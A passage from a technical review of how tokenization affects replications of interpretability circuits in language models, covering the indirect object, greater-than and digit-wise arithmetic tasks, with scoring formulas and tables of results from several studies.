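| One list, with each name a single token in every model | The same sentences, positions and scores work for all models | No evidence about split names |
| A separate list of single-token names for each model | More names per model, with the original scoring | The models read different names, which adds another confound |
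| Names with equal token counts within each model | Split names, with prompts that still line up | The name groups differ between models, and some pairs need whole-answer scores |
| Any names, with a schema | The widest range of names | Results depend on the choice of spans, and totals can hide what happens at each piece |

Most recent studies, including those of Xu and Venkatesh, used single-token names. For each model, Venkatesh filtered 500 sentences sampled from a shared set of 26 million. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because its single-token answer makes success easy to score. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes the task as using single-token names. Haklay and colleagues' schemas are the main exception.

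For a first replication, the shared list is the best choice because it rules out split names as an explanation for any difference. The list can also be long. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida voter records, against the tokenizers of 12 language models. They found 4,052 that are one token in all 12, about 40 times as many as Wang and colleagues used.

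The check that each name is a single token has to include the space before the name. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, report that GPT-2 splits "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy", probably because they tokenized it without a leading space. Someone replicating the task who tests names without the space could reject many that would be single tokens in the middle of a sentence.

A second experiment could use names with equal token counts. GPT-2 also splits many names, so a replicator can compare one-token and two-token names in the model whose circuit is best understood, without changing the model.

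### What single-token names show beyond GPT-2

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and the variables they use, includes a shared data set for running the indirect object task on several model families. The data set has 40,000 prompts, built from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Mueller and colleagues checked that each name was one token in all their models by placing it in the sentence "I am {name}", which gives the name a leading space. They divided the prompts equally into four sets with no names in common, so users can test whether a circuit generalizes to new names, though only to other single-token names.

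They measured accuracy in two ways, either by comparing only the two names or by requiring the right name to be the model's top prediction out of the whole vocabulary. They also measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the full model's logit difference:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

distance = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here m is the logit difference, N the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with every component replaced by its activation from an altered prompt. C_k is a circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections. A distance of 0 means that circuits of every size match the model. The table gives the distance for a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and altered inputs:

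| Model | Right name beats wrong name | Right name is top prediction | Distance, circuits found by this method | Distance, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99% | 92% | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 99% | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 69% | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The accuracy figures help explain why Llama 3 8B did worse than GPT-2 small in the results from Haklay and colleagues. In MIB, Llama 3.1 8B always ranked the right name above the wrong one, yet its top prediction was correct only 69% of the time. Every name was a single token, so when the top prediction was wrong, it must have been something other than either name. Split names are therefore probably not the main reason for the similar accuracy that Haklay and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B.

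Scores for GPT-2 small itself vary just as much. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%, compared with 92% or 99% in MIB and 57% in Xu's study. A replicator who finds lower accuracy in a new model should first run GPT-2 small on the same prompts with the same scoring.

The distances show that relatively small circuits can perform the task in all four models, but not that the circuits use the same algorithm. Mueller and colleagues examined the position and token signals in individual heads only in GPT-2 small, using the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They found that heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 fit the position signal best, while 8.10 fit the token signal. They left the corresponding heads in the other three models for future work.

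The method also affects how well a circuit transfers. Patching each connection separately gave a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen2.5, with the same single-token names. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method. Without the comparison to other methods, the gap could easily have looked like a difference between the models.

#### Newer models and the limits of component lists

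*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used MIB's data to test Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and instruction-tuned versions of the first two. All five scored 100%. Li and Subramani say they scored each model's top prediction. Gemma 2 2B reached only 82% on that measure in MIB, so the two studies must differ in how they scored answers or selected prompts. Either way, newer models have no trouble choosing between two single-token names.

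They mainly asked whether circuits are consistent across prompts and specific to a task. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLPs with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of that task's prompts. With the same attribution method as in the table above, a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a prompt belonged to the task's circuit.

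But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Li and Subramani also measured the overlap between circuits, dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. Circuits that two attribution methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

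These numbers are a reason to be cautious when comparing lists of components, even when the tokens match. Differences between Llama's list and GPT-2's may come from the attribution method, and similar components may be ones that the model needs for almost any task. The lists may also cover different kinds of component. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, while MLPs made up over 90% of the circuits that one method found in the Gemma models.

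Closer analysis of heads also shows differences between models that share a tokenizer. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, with all its components active. But the one active negative name mover in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's score, while such heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names. In their patching experiments, the Medium head was the most important one for the logit difference.

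Prompt wording and name order can also affect the circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the task one prompt at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, the circuit depends strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia it is more sensitive to small changes in wording. Replicators who replace the names should therefore keep the same mix of templates and name orders, or they may mistake an effect of the prompts for an effect of the tokenizer.

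### What the filter leaves out

Nayeem and Rafiei's 4,052 shared names are 0.8% of the names they checked. Individual tokenizers have between 4,998 and 20,020 single-token names. Counting distinct names exaggerates the loss, because single-token names tend to be common, so they make up a larger share of names in ordinary text. But the filter still gives an unrepresentative sample.

Nayeem and Rafiei used 7,469 fairly common names to estimate how several traits affect the odds that at least one tokenizer has a single token for a name. Each standard deviation of log frequency multiplied the odds by 2.94, and each standard deviation of length multiplied them by 0.51. After adjustment for frequency and length, men's names still had 3.36 times the odds of women's names, and names associated with Black Americans had 0.42 times the odds of those associated with white Americans. Without adjustment,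 the share of names with a single token in at least one tokenizer ranged from 12.1% for Black women's names to 64.8% for white men's names.

The names come from American records, so the study can't show how often tokenizers split names from other countries. Tokenizers built mainly from English text would presumably split more of those. The lists used by Wang and colleagues and in MIB were drawn from English first names, so they were narrow even before the filter.

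This bias may matter because An and Rudinger found signs that models process one-token names differently from split names. They put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled BERT. The resulting patterns almost perfectly separated one-token names from longer ones, even within the same race and gender. GPT-2 showed a similar but weaker effect. Split names also tend to be rarer, so token count may not fully explain the difference.

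Nayeem and Rafiei tried to control for frequency. They matched 200 single-token names with 200 names of two or three tokens, choosing the pairs with the lowest values of:

score = |Δ log count| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 D

Each Δ is the difference between the two names. The shares measure how strongly a name is associated with one race or gender, and D is 1 if the first letters differ and 0 otherwise. Nayeem and Rafiei put the names into prompts ending "In one adjective, [name] seems" and read the probabilities of adjectives from a middle layer of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 3B. The two kinds of name gave systematically different results. They don't attribute the difference to tokenization alone, because they couldn't measure how often each name appeared in the models' training data.

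Neither study tested the indirect object task. A model could associate different adjectives with Marina and Mary and still use the same heads to identify who received the drink. The studies are a reason to test names that are split into multiple tokens, but they don't show that the circuit changes.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have traced the indirect object circuit with names chosen because the tokenizer splits them. Haklay and colleagues came closest, since Llama 3's tokenizer may have split some of their names, but they didn't report results for those names separately. Franco and colleagues traced the task in four languages and found that models reuse many components across languages but often send different signals between them. That experiment changes the language as well as the tokens, so it can't isolate the effect of splitting a name.

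Existing methods could cover much of the experiment. Nayeem and Rafiei's matching method could supply comparable one-token and split names. Franco and colleagues' tracing method would avoid the need to align prompts, because it needs only one run of the model and no altered prompt. It starts from the components that most directly raise the score of the right answer, then works backwards through the signals that made each head attend where it did. With a split name, the trace could start from the score of "Mar" and show whether the name movers attend to "Mar" or "ina".

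## Rebuilding the greater-than task

Researchers can avoid split names in the indirect object task by choosing other names, but no choice of year avoids the problem in the greater-than task for Llama, Gemma or Qwen. These models' tokenizers split every four-digit year, and they never keep the last two digits together as one token. Replicating the task in these models therefore requires changing the scoring, the prompt or the task itself, and each change affects how much researchers can learn about the GPT-2 circuit from the result.

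### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues used a single template, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and varied the noun (120 options), the century (11 to 17) and the last two digits of the start year (02 to 98). They excluded years that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, then dropped the first and last remaining year of each century so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that GPT-2's tokenizer would naturally produce as a two-digit token.

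Most prompts have many right answers, so comparing one right token with one wrong token would miss most of the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues used the probability difference instead. For the start year 1732, it is:

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > 32 − Σ p(y) for y ≤ 32

Here p(y) is the probability of the two-digit token y. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered 99 would also do well, so a second measure, p(33) − p(31), tests the sharpness of the cutoff. GPT-2 small averaged 0.06 on it.

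To find the components responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along a chosen route through the model. They took the replacement activations from "01" prompts, in which 01 replaces the last two digits of the start year ("from the year 1701 to the year 17"). With these activations, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 instead raises the probability of years after 01, including wrong answers such as 15.

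| Components | Position | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs 0 to 3, heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | "32" in the start year | prepare the information that later heads copy |
| Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 | the final "17" | attend to "32" and copy it |
| MLP 8 | the final "17" | works mainly through the later MLPs |
| MLPs 9 and 10 | the final "17" | raise the years after 32 |
| MLP 11 | the final "17" | raises roughly the first 50 years after 32 |

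Hanna and colleagues tested the heads and MLPs that act at the final "17" by giving them the normal prompt and the rest of the model the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 0.727, most of the full model's score. Swapping the two prompts gave −0.366. No single neuron in MLP 10 performs the greater-than comparison, but the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons together perform a rough version of it.

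Attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and MLPs do the comparison. A model with a different tokenizer could use attention heads and MLPs in the same roles, but the circuit's details couldn't carry over because they depend on one token holding the last two digits of the start year and one token completing the answer.

Researchers still use the circuit as a reference answer, for example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), but a different method gives somewhat different results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* approximated GPT-2 small's MLPs with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. For a start year of 1711, most of the influential features ran from the token "11" to the final position, as the original circuit would suggest. But some of the strongest features promoted large numbers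 almost regardless of the start year, whereas the MLPs in Hanna and colleagues' circuit move the cutoff with the start year. Goodfire chose its features from that one prompt, which may account for the difference. Two analyses can therefore disagree this much even when the model and tokenizer are the same.

### Why Llama 3 scores zero

Haklay and colleagues ran the unchanged template on GPT-2 small, which had 100% accuracy, and Llama 3 8B, which had 0.0%. Llama 3 produced spaces instead of a year and gave the right answers a low probability.

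Their explanation is that Llama 3 has "presumably" never seen a two-digit token followed by another two-digit token. This is nearly certain for ordinary text, because the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a two-digit token always ends its number. A space is therefore a sensible continuation when the prompt ends with the token "17".

Other evidence shows that an unfamiliar split can greatly reduce accuracy. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes an exact arithmetic circuit built into the weights of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which normally puts one to three digits in each number token. When the circuit wrote its results one digit at a time, the model solved 22 of 60 school mathematics problems, down from 41 for the unmodified model. In 18 of the 19 problems lost, the arithmetic was exact and the model made its mistake afterwards. When the circuit used Granite's normal digit groups,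 the model solved 42. Qwen 3.5 4B, which always splits numbers into single digits, lost no accuracy when the circuit wrote one digit at a time.

The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B can compare four-digit numbers. In a study described at the end of this section, it correctly answered 98.1% of direct questions about them.

### Scoring a year in two steps

Tokenizers that make every digit a separate token, such as those of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, can keep the original prompt. After "17", the natural next token is the tens digit of the end year, and only the scoring has to change. The probability of a complete year is:

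P(17tu) = P(t) × P(u given t)

For a start year of 1732, an end year with a tens digit of 4 or more is always right, and one with a tens digit of 2 or less is always wrong. A tens digit of 3 is right only if the units digit is between 3 and 9, so the experimenter adds the 3 to the prompt and reads the probabilities of the next digit.

Suppose that after "17" a model spreads its probability as follows, and that after "173" it gives the digits 3 to 9 a total of 0.90 and the digits 0 to 2 a total of 0.10:

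| Tens digit | Probability | Right units digits | Adds to right years | Adds to wrong years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.04 | none | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3 to 9 | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 4 to 9 | 0.65 | any | 0.65 | 0 |
| Total | 0.99 | | 0.92 | 0.07 |

The probability difference is 0.92 − 0.07 = 0.85. Scoring the tens digit alone would give the same model 0.91 if 3 counted as right and 0.31 if it counted as wrong. The error is largest when the end year is likely to fall in the same decade as the start year, which is common for wars.

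This calculation takes two runs of the model and assumes that a units digit always follows the tens digit. Checking that assumption takes a run for each of the ten tens digits. A shortcut is to use only start years that end in 9. If the start year is 1739, for example, a tens digit of 3 is always wrong, so the first predicted digit is enough to tell whether the end year is later. But this leaves at most nine usable start years per century and never tests whether the model compares units digits.

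Llama 3 needs a different prompt as well. Its tokenizer splits 1732 into 173 and 2, so the prompt has to stop before the end year, and the first predicted token is 17t, where t is the tens digit. The prompt should end with a space, because Llama 3 makes the space before a number a separate token, but a GPT-2 prompt should not. The answers 174 to 179 are correct, 170 to 172 are wrong, and whether 173 is correct again depends on the last digit.

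Without "17" in the prompt, the model can also choose another century. An answer that begins with 180 is a perfectly good end to a war that started in 1732. Dividing by the total probability of the tokens 170 to 179 removes this choice from the score:

P(t given 17) = P(17t) / [P(170) + P(171) + … + P(179)]

This makes the score comparable with GPT-2's, which also measures the last two digits given that the century is 17. The total should appear alongside it, because a patch that makes the model choose another century would otherwise go unnoticed. GPT-2 also handles the shorter prompt well. When Hanna and colleagues removed the final "17", GPT-2 gave at least 89% of the probability to valid ways of starting or writing the end year. Running GPT-2 on this prompt would show which of its components matter for choosing the century, so that a researcher doesn't mistake their counterparts in Llama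 3 for something only Llama 3 has.

#### The comparison prompts

The 01 prompts change along with the tokens:

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start year 1732 | 17, 32 | 1, 7, 3, 2 | 173, 2 |
| End of the prompt | "to the year 17" | "to the year 17" | "to the year" and a space |
| Right at the first prediction | 33 to 99 | 4 to 9 | 174 to 179 |
| Needs a second prediction | none | 3, then 3 to 9 | 173, then 3 to 9 |
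| Comparison year 1701 | 17, 01 | 1, 7, 0, 1 | 170, 1 |
| Tokens that differ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In GPT-2, the two prompts differ at a single token position. In the other models, they differ at two, and patching only one of them creates a mixture of the two prompts. For example, replacing only the tens-digit token at the model's input changes the start year to 1702. Patching both positions together avoids this.

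Changing one digit at a time can separate the two comparisons that a digit-by-digit answer requires. Replacing 1732 with 1702 changes only the tens digit, so the effect should appear in the first prediction. Replacing 1738 with 1731 changes only the units digit, and the experimenter measures the effect by supplying "173" in the end year and scoring the next digit. Only 9 is correct after 1738, while any digit from 2 to 9 is correct after 1731. The relevant components act at the position of the supplied 3 (or of the token 173 in Llama 3), so a search restricted to the end of the original prompt would miss them.

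The second prediction also involves a condition that GPT-2 does not have to check separately. The units digit matters only if the end year has the same tens digit as the start year. After "174", any units digit is correct. A model that writes years digit by digit therefore has to check whether the tens digits match, and heads that do this could appear in its circuit even if it otherwise compares numbers the same way GPT-2 does.

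Using 01 as the comparison year creates a smaller problem. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit's heads attend only weakly to the start year when it ends in 01, and that GPT-2's vectors for 02 to 09 lie apart from those for the other two-digit tokens. Some of the effect of a 01 prompt in GPT-2 may therefore come from the unusual token. Tokenizers that split every digit have no "01" token, so the same comparison year may disrupt models that use them less. Repeating some of the experiment with another early year, such as 1711, would show whether this matters.

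How a schema divides the year also matters. One schema that Haklay and colleagues generated automatically for GPT-2's greater-than prompts put the whole start year in a single span. Small circuits found with it matched the full model less well than those found with schemas that separated "17" from "32". For a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the tens and units digits should probably each have their own span.

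A model that splits a year into digits must also combine them, and small models may do this in late layers. *Date Fragments* (2025) trained simple classifiers on each layer of four Qwen2.5 models to detect when two differently written dates are the same. For dates between 1600 and 2010, accuracy reached 80% at layer 12 in the 0.5B model, 15 in the 1.5B model, 8 in the 3B model and 4 in the 7B model. Matching dates is harder than reading one year, so the models probably combine a year's digits earlier than these layers. Still, the components that combine digits are more likely to overlap with those that compare years in a small model, which is a reason to run the new task on a larger one.

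### Keeping the comparison simpler

Two-step scoring stays closest to the original experiment but takes a lot of work. An alternative is to choose models whose tokenizers preserve the two-digit pairs. Tigges and colleagues ran 200 prompts from Hanna and colleagues' generator on Pythia models and measured the original probability difference. Xu used Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, leaving out twentieth-century years because all three tokenizers merge them. Each model gave a valid answer to 99.6% of the prompts. Choosing models this way is the cleanest way to learn whether the GPT-2 circuit exists in other models. However, this approach can't show what happens when a tokenizer splits years differently, and it excludes Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the families most people want to know about.

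Another option is to use two-digit numbers. Llama 3 has a single token for each of them, so a prompt such as "The trip lasted from day 32 to day" needs only one prediction. The replication would first have to test GPT-2 on the same prompts, since its circuit may not handle them. The year circuit isn't limited to dates. On its own, it recovered 88.9% of GPT-2's performance on prompts about prices that range "from $1732 to $17". But those prompts kept the four-digit format and supplied the first two digits of the answer.

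Tokenizers that split every digit use two tokens even for a two-digit number. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) worked around this for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. Their prompt gives one worked example, then reads "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" followed by a space. The two numbers always have different first digits, as about 90% of two-digit pairs do, so the first digit of the answer is enough to tell which number the model output. All numbers in an experiment have the same length, so each role stays at a fixed token position.

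Their results also show that scoring only one digit can count a wrong answer as a success. In one test, the clean prompt contained 55 and 70, and the corrupted prompt contained 55 and 33. Copying the full residual stream at the last digit of the second number from the clean run into the corrupted run made the model answer 30, which is in neither prompt and combines the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. A score based on the first digit counts this as a successful switch from 55 to 33. Hindupur and colleagues therefore repeated their main patches with the whole number scored and got very similar results. Any study of numbers split into several tokens should include this check.

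The mechanism found in Qwen2.5 resembles GPT-2's in outline. Head 14.14 copies the first number to the position of the second, and twelve neurons in MLPs 14 and 15 do much of the comparison. As in GPT-2, attention moves a number and MLPs compare, even though Qwen2.5 splits the numbers into digits. The comparison happens at the second number instead of at the end of the prompt, but in the GPT-2 task the prompt has no second number because the model has to write it. This is encouraging evidence that the same split between attention and MLPs can survive a change of tokenizer, though it comes from one model on a different task.

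### Asking a yes-or-no question

The most convenient redesign is to have the model judge a comparison instead of completing one. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the scores of "Yes" and "No". Both answers are single tokens however the tokenizer splits the numbers. All six models scored at least 98%.

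For each clean prompt, whose answer was "Yes", Bhardia and colleagues made a corrupted one by swapping the two numbers. They then patched the output of each attention head at the last position from the clean run into the corrupted run. The table gives the recovery scores of the top heads, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recovery):

| Model | Highest-scoring head | Second | Third | Highest ÷ second |
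|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1: 0.317 | 17.11: 0.277 | 15.9: 0.167 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5: 0.371 | 24.7: 0.204 | 24.0: 0.073 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5: 0.332 | 23.0: 0.168 | 27.8: 0.161 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.15: 0.217 | 20.1: 0.126 | 18.4: 0.118 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.4: 0.232 | 13.21: 0.090 | 31.3: 0.065 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25.8: 0.083 | 38.14: 0.070 | 31.3: 0.068 | 1.2 |

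Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localized circuit, in which one or two heads write a "greater than" signal, and that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 spread the computation over many components. As a second line of evidence, they plot the residual stream along its two main directions of variation. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" overlap before the layer of the important heads and separate after it. In Llama 3, they are already separate at layer 13, two layers before its top head. In Gemma 2, they begin to separate around layer 18, seven layers before its top head.

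Bhardia and colleagues describe the top heads of both Gemma 2 and Llama 3 as not sharply distinguished from the rest, but the head scores support this only for Gemma 2. Llama 3's top head, 15.4, scores 2.6 times as high as the next one, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. Its score is also slightly higher than that of the top head in Qwen2.5 7B. They traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models because they saw no clear set of heads to trace in the other two. By these scores, they should have traced the connections of head 15.4 as well.

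The pattern is also less uniform within the Qwen family than the conclusion suggests. The strongest connection found between two heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3 1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5 3B, 0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.02 in Qwen3 4B. A route through a few heads explains a good deal in the two smallest models but rather little in the other two.

#### Is the tokenizer responsible?

The positions that Bhardia and colleagues report show how each tokenizer split the numbers. In every model, the first number starts at position 3, after a start token, "Is" and a space. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2, the second number starts at position 9, which leaves room for four digits, the ">" sign and another space. In Llama 3, it starts at position 7, so the first number takes only two tokens. Llama 3's grouping rule puts three digits in the first token and one in the second, so 1923 becomes "192" and "3".

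This changes the meaning of one of their findings. They report that all the models are sensitive to the most significant digit of each number, but in Llama 3 the token at that position contains the three most significant digits. Llama 3 can therefore compare 1923 and 1987 using only their first tokens, 192 and 198, whereas a model that splits every digit needs the third digit because the first two are the same.

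If digit splitting produced the Qwen pattern, Gemma 2 should show it too, because it splits numbers the same way. But Gemma 2 has the second-weakest concentration of the six models, ahead of only Qwen3 1.7B, whose two leading heads are nearly tied, and by far the lowest top score. Digit splitting alone therefore doesn't explain the results. Three-digit tokens could still explain part of what is distinctive about Llama 3, the only model in the study that has them. Model size is another confound, because the Qwen models have 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, while Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have 8 and 9 billion.

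The same method could test the tokenizer's role inside Llama 3. Llama 3 encodes three-digit numbers as single tokens but splits four-digit numbers, so asking both "Is 192 > 198?" and "Is 1923 > 1987?" would change the tokenization without changing the model. Bhardia and colleagues compared number lengths in Qwen2.5 3B, where heads 24.5 and 24.7 ranked first for numbers of two, four and eight digits. But Qwen2.5 splits all of these into single digits, so that result shows only that the heads can handle more tokens of the same kind.

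#### A different task from continuing a year

Even a perfect result on yes-or-no questions would not replicate the GPT-2 circuit. Bhardia and colleagues chose this format to find a circuit for true-or-false judgments rather than one that continues a pattern. Their models receive both numbers and judge the comparison. In the original task, GPT-2 receives one year and has to promote dozens of possible answers at once, such as the tokens 33 to 99. MLPs 9 to 11 do this, and a model that answers "Yes" or "No" doesn't need such components.

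The wording of a prompt can change which circuit GPT-2 uses. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32 as the next token, and Hanna and colleagues found that it relies on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs, although the year circuit could have solved the problem. Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it uses the year circuit and wrongly predicts years after 1732. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that different templates for the same task activated different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. Greater-than was among the tasks they tested.

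Qwen2.5 7B allows a direct comparison between prompt formats because both Hindupur and colleagues and Bhardia and colleagues studied it, the former in its instruction-tuned version. With "The maximum of", the key head is 14.14, which acts at the second number. With the yes-or-no question, it is 18.15, which acts at the end of the prompt. Both studies used the same tokenizer, so it can't explain the difference.

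The two findings may describe successive steps. Bhardia and colleagues patched individual heads only at the last position, so they would have missed a head like 14.14. The model might compare the numbers at the second number's position, and head 18.15 might then copy the result to the last position. In that case, the "Yes" and "No" prompts would separate at the last position just after layer 18, as they do in the plots. Patching heads at the second number's position on the yes-or-no prompts would test whether head 18.15 computes the answer or only copies it.

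## Whether splitting digits changes the circuit for arithmetic

The tokenizer also determines how much of the answer a model has to produce at once. Llama 3 has a single token for 578, so after "347 + 231 =" it has to produce all three digits in one forward pass. Gemma 2 predicts "5", "7" and "8" in three forward passes, with any earlier digits already in the context.

Carries complicate addition when a model writes one digit at a time. In 347 + 265 = 612, Gemma 2 writes the 6 first, and to get it right it must work out that the lower digits carry 1 into the hundreds. It therefore sometimes needs information about digits it doesn't have to write yet. Two models that both add perfectly could still use different circuits if their tokenizers split numbers differently, because they solve different problems at each step.

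### Separate neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that produce each digit of a sum. They studied Gemma 2 9B and three models with a token for every three-digit number: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. All four models got at least 98.5% of the additions right.

Each prompt gave one solved example before the question, as in "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =". None of the sums involved a carry, so each digit of the answer depended on just two input digits. For 347 + 231, these were 7 and 1 for the units, 4 and 3 for the tens, and 3 and 2 for the hundreds.

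To select neurons, Baeumel and colleagues grouped 1,000 additions by the pair of digits at one position. For the units, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same group because both require 7 + 1. They then gave each MLP neuron a Fisher score for that position:

F = Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ_c n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of prompts in group *c*, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that group, and μ is its mean over all prompts. A neuron scores high if its activation differs between digit pairs but varies little among prompts with the same pair. The neurons that score above a threshold form the candidate circuit for that digit. Baeumel and colleagues searched only the layers after attention has brought both numbers to the last token, which happens at layers 15 and 16 in Llama 3 8B.

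A neuron can respond to a digit without affecting the answer, so they tested each candidate circuit by activation patching. In their example, they run the model on 347 + 231, whose answer is 578, but replace the activations of its units-digit neurons with those from a run on 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. The model then answers 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773.

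The table shows how often such a swap changed the answer to exactly the intended number, over 200 pairs of prompts that differed in every digit of the second number:

| Model | Addition: units | Tens | Hundreds | Subtraction: units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

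When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points on average. The intended answer gained 31 points, and other combinations of digits from the two sums gained 18. The remaining 30 points went to other numbers, so the swap often damaged the answer as well as changing the digit.

In Llama 3 70B, the original answer lost only 37 points, and the intended one gained 23. The larger model's rates are therefore low mostly because its original answer stayed the same, not because the wrong digits changed. Its digit neurons may be just as specialized but have less effect on the output.

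These circuits are large. In Llama 3 8B, the three sets together contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer. Baeumel and colleagues report each result at the threshold that worked best, apparently on the same prompts, so the rates are probably somewhat inflated. Still, swapping the units neurons mostly leaves the hundreds digit unchanged, which is hard to explain unless the model processes the digits at least partly separately.

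Parts of the model other than the units neurons probably handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues took the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. If the units neurons also transmitted the carry, the answer should be 582. The probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, rose much more.

The highest-scoring neurons also varied with the operation. In Llama 3 8B, addition and subtraction shared on average 19% of the top 100 neurons per layer for the units digit, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds.

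### Gemma 2 at its first digit

Baeumel and colleagues write in their abstract that digit circuits exist whether a model encodes numbers digit by digit or as one token. The results for Gemma 2 9B, which they put in an appendix, support only a weak version of this claim. After attention brings the numbers to the last token, at layer 28, they found:

- a hundreds circuit with 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer, which lasts until the end of the model
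- a tens circuit that is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks drastically
- no units circuit at all

At this point, Gemma 2 has to write only the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the short-lived tens circuit checks whether a carry will change that digit. Their sums had no carries, but the model would still have to check. Swapping the hundreds neurons raised the probability of the other sum's hundreds digit by about 90 percentage points. Baeumel and colleagues call this test "somewhat trivial" because it replaces most of the neurons in each layer.

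In the same appendix, they say the two kinds of model learn "fundamentally different arithmetic tasks". This description fits their data better than the abstract does. They found three working digit circuits in Llama 3, compared with one and part of another in Gemma 2.

The missing units circuit doesn't show that Gemma 2 lacks neurons for adding units, because Baeumel and colleagues examined only the first step of its answer. A fairer comparison would look for a tens circuit after appending "5" to the prompt, and for a units circuit after appending "57" instead. If both appeared, Gemma 2 would have counterparts to all three Llama 3 circuits and would use them one after another. If the same neurons handled every digit, it would have one circuit that it reuses. The published results can't distinguish these possibilities. They also come from only one digit-splitting model, which differs from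 Llama 3 in many ways besides its tokenizer.

### Reading digits and writing digits

A tokenizer normally splits numbers the same way in the question and the answer, so comparing ordinary models can't show which split matters. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the two by training small four-layer models from scratch on three-digit addition. The models differed only in whether the question, the answer or both used one token per digit.

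They wrote the numbers backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A model that writes the units first never needs to look ahead for a carry. For each design, they trained probes on the five most accurate models to read each digit of the answer from the residual stream at "=":

| Question | Answer | Sums correct | Answer digits that the probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% | the first only |
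| whole numbers | digits | 98.6% | the first only |
| digits | whole numbers | 98.9% | all three |
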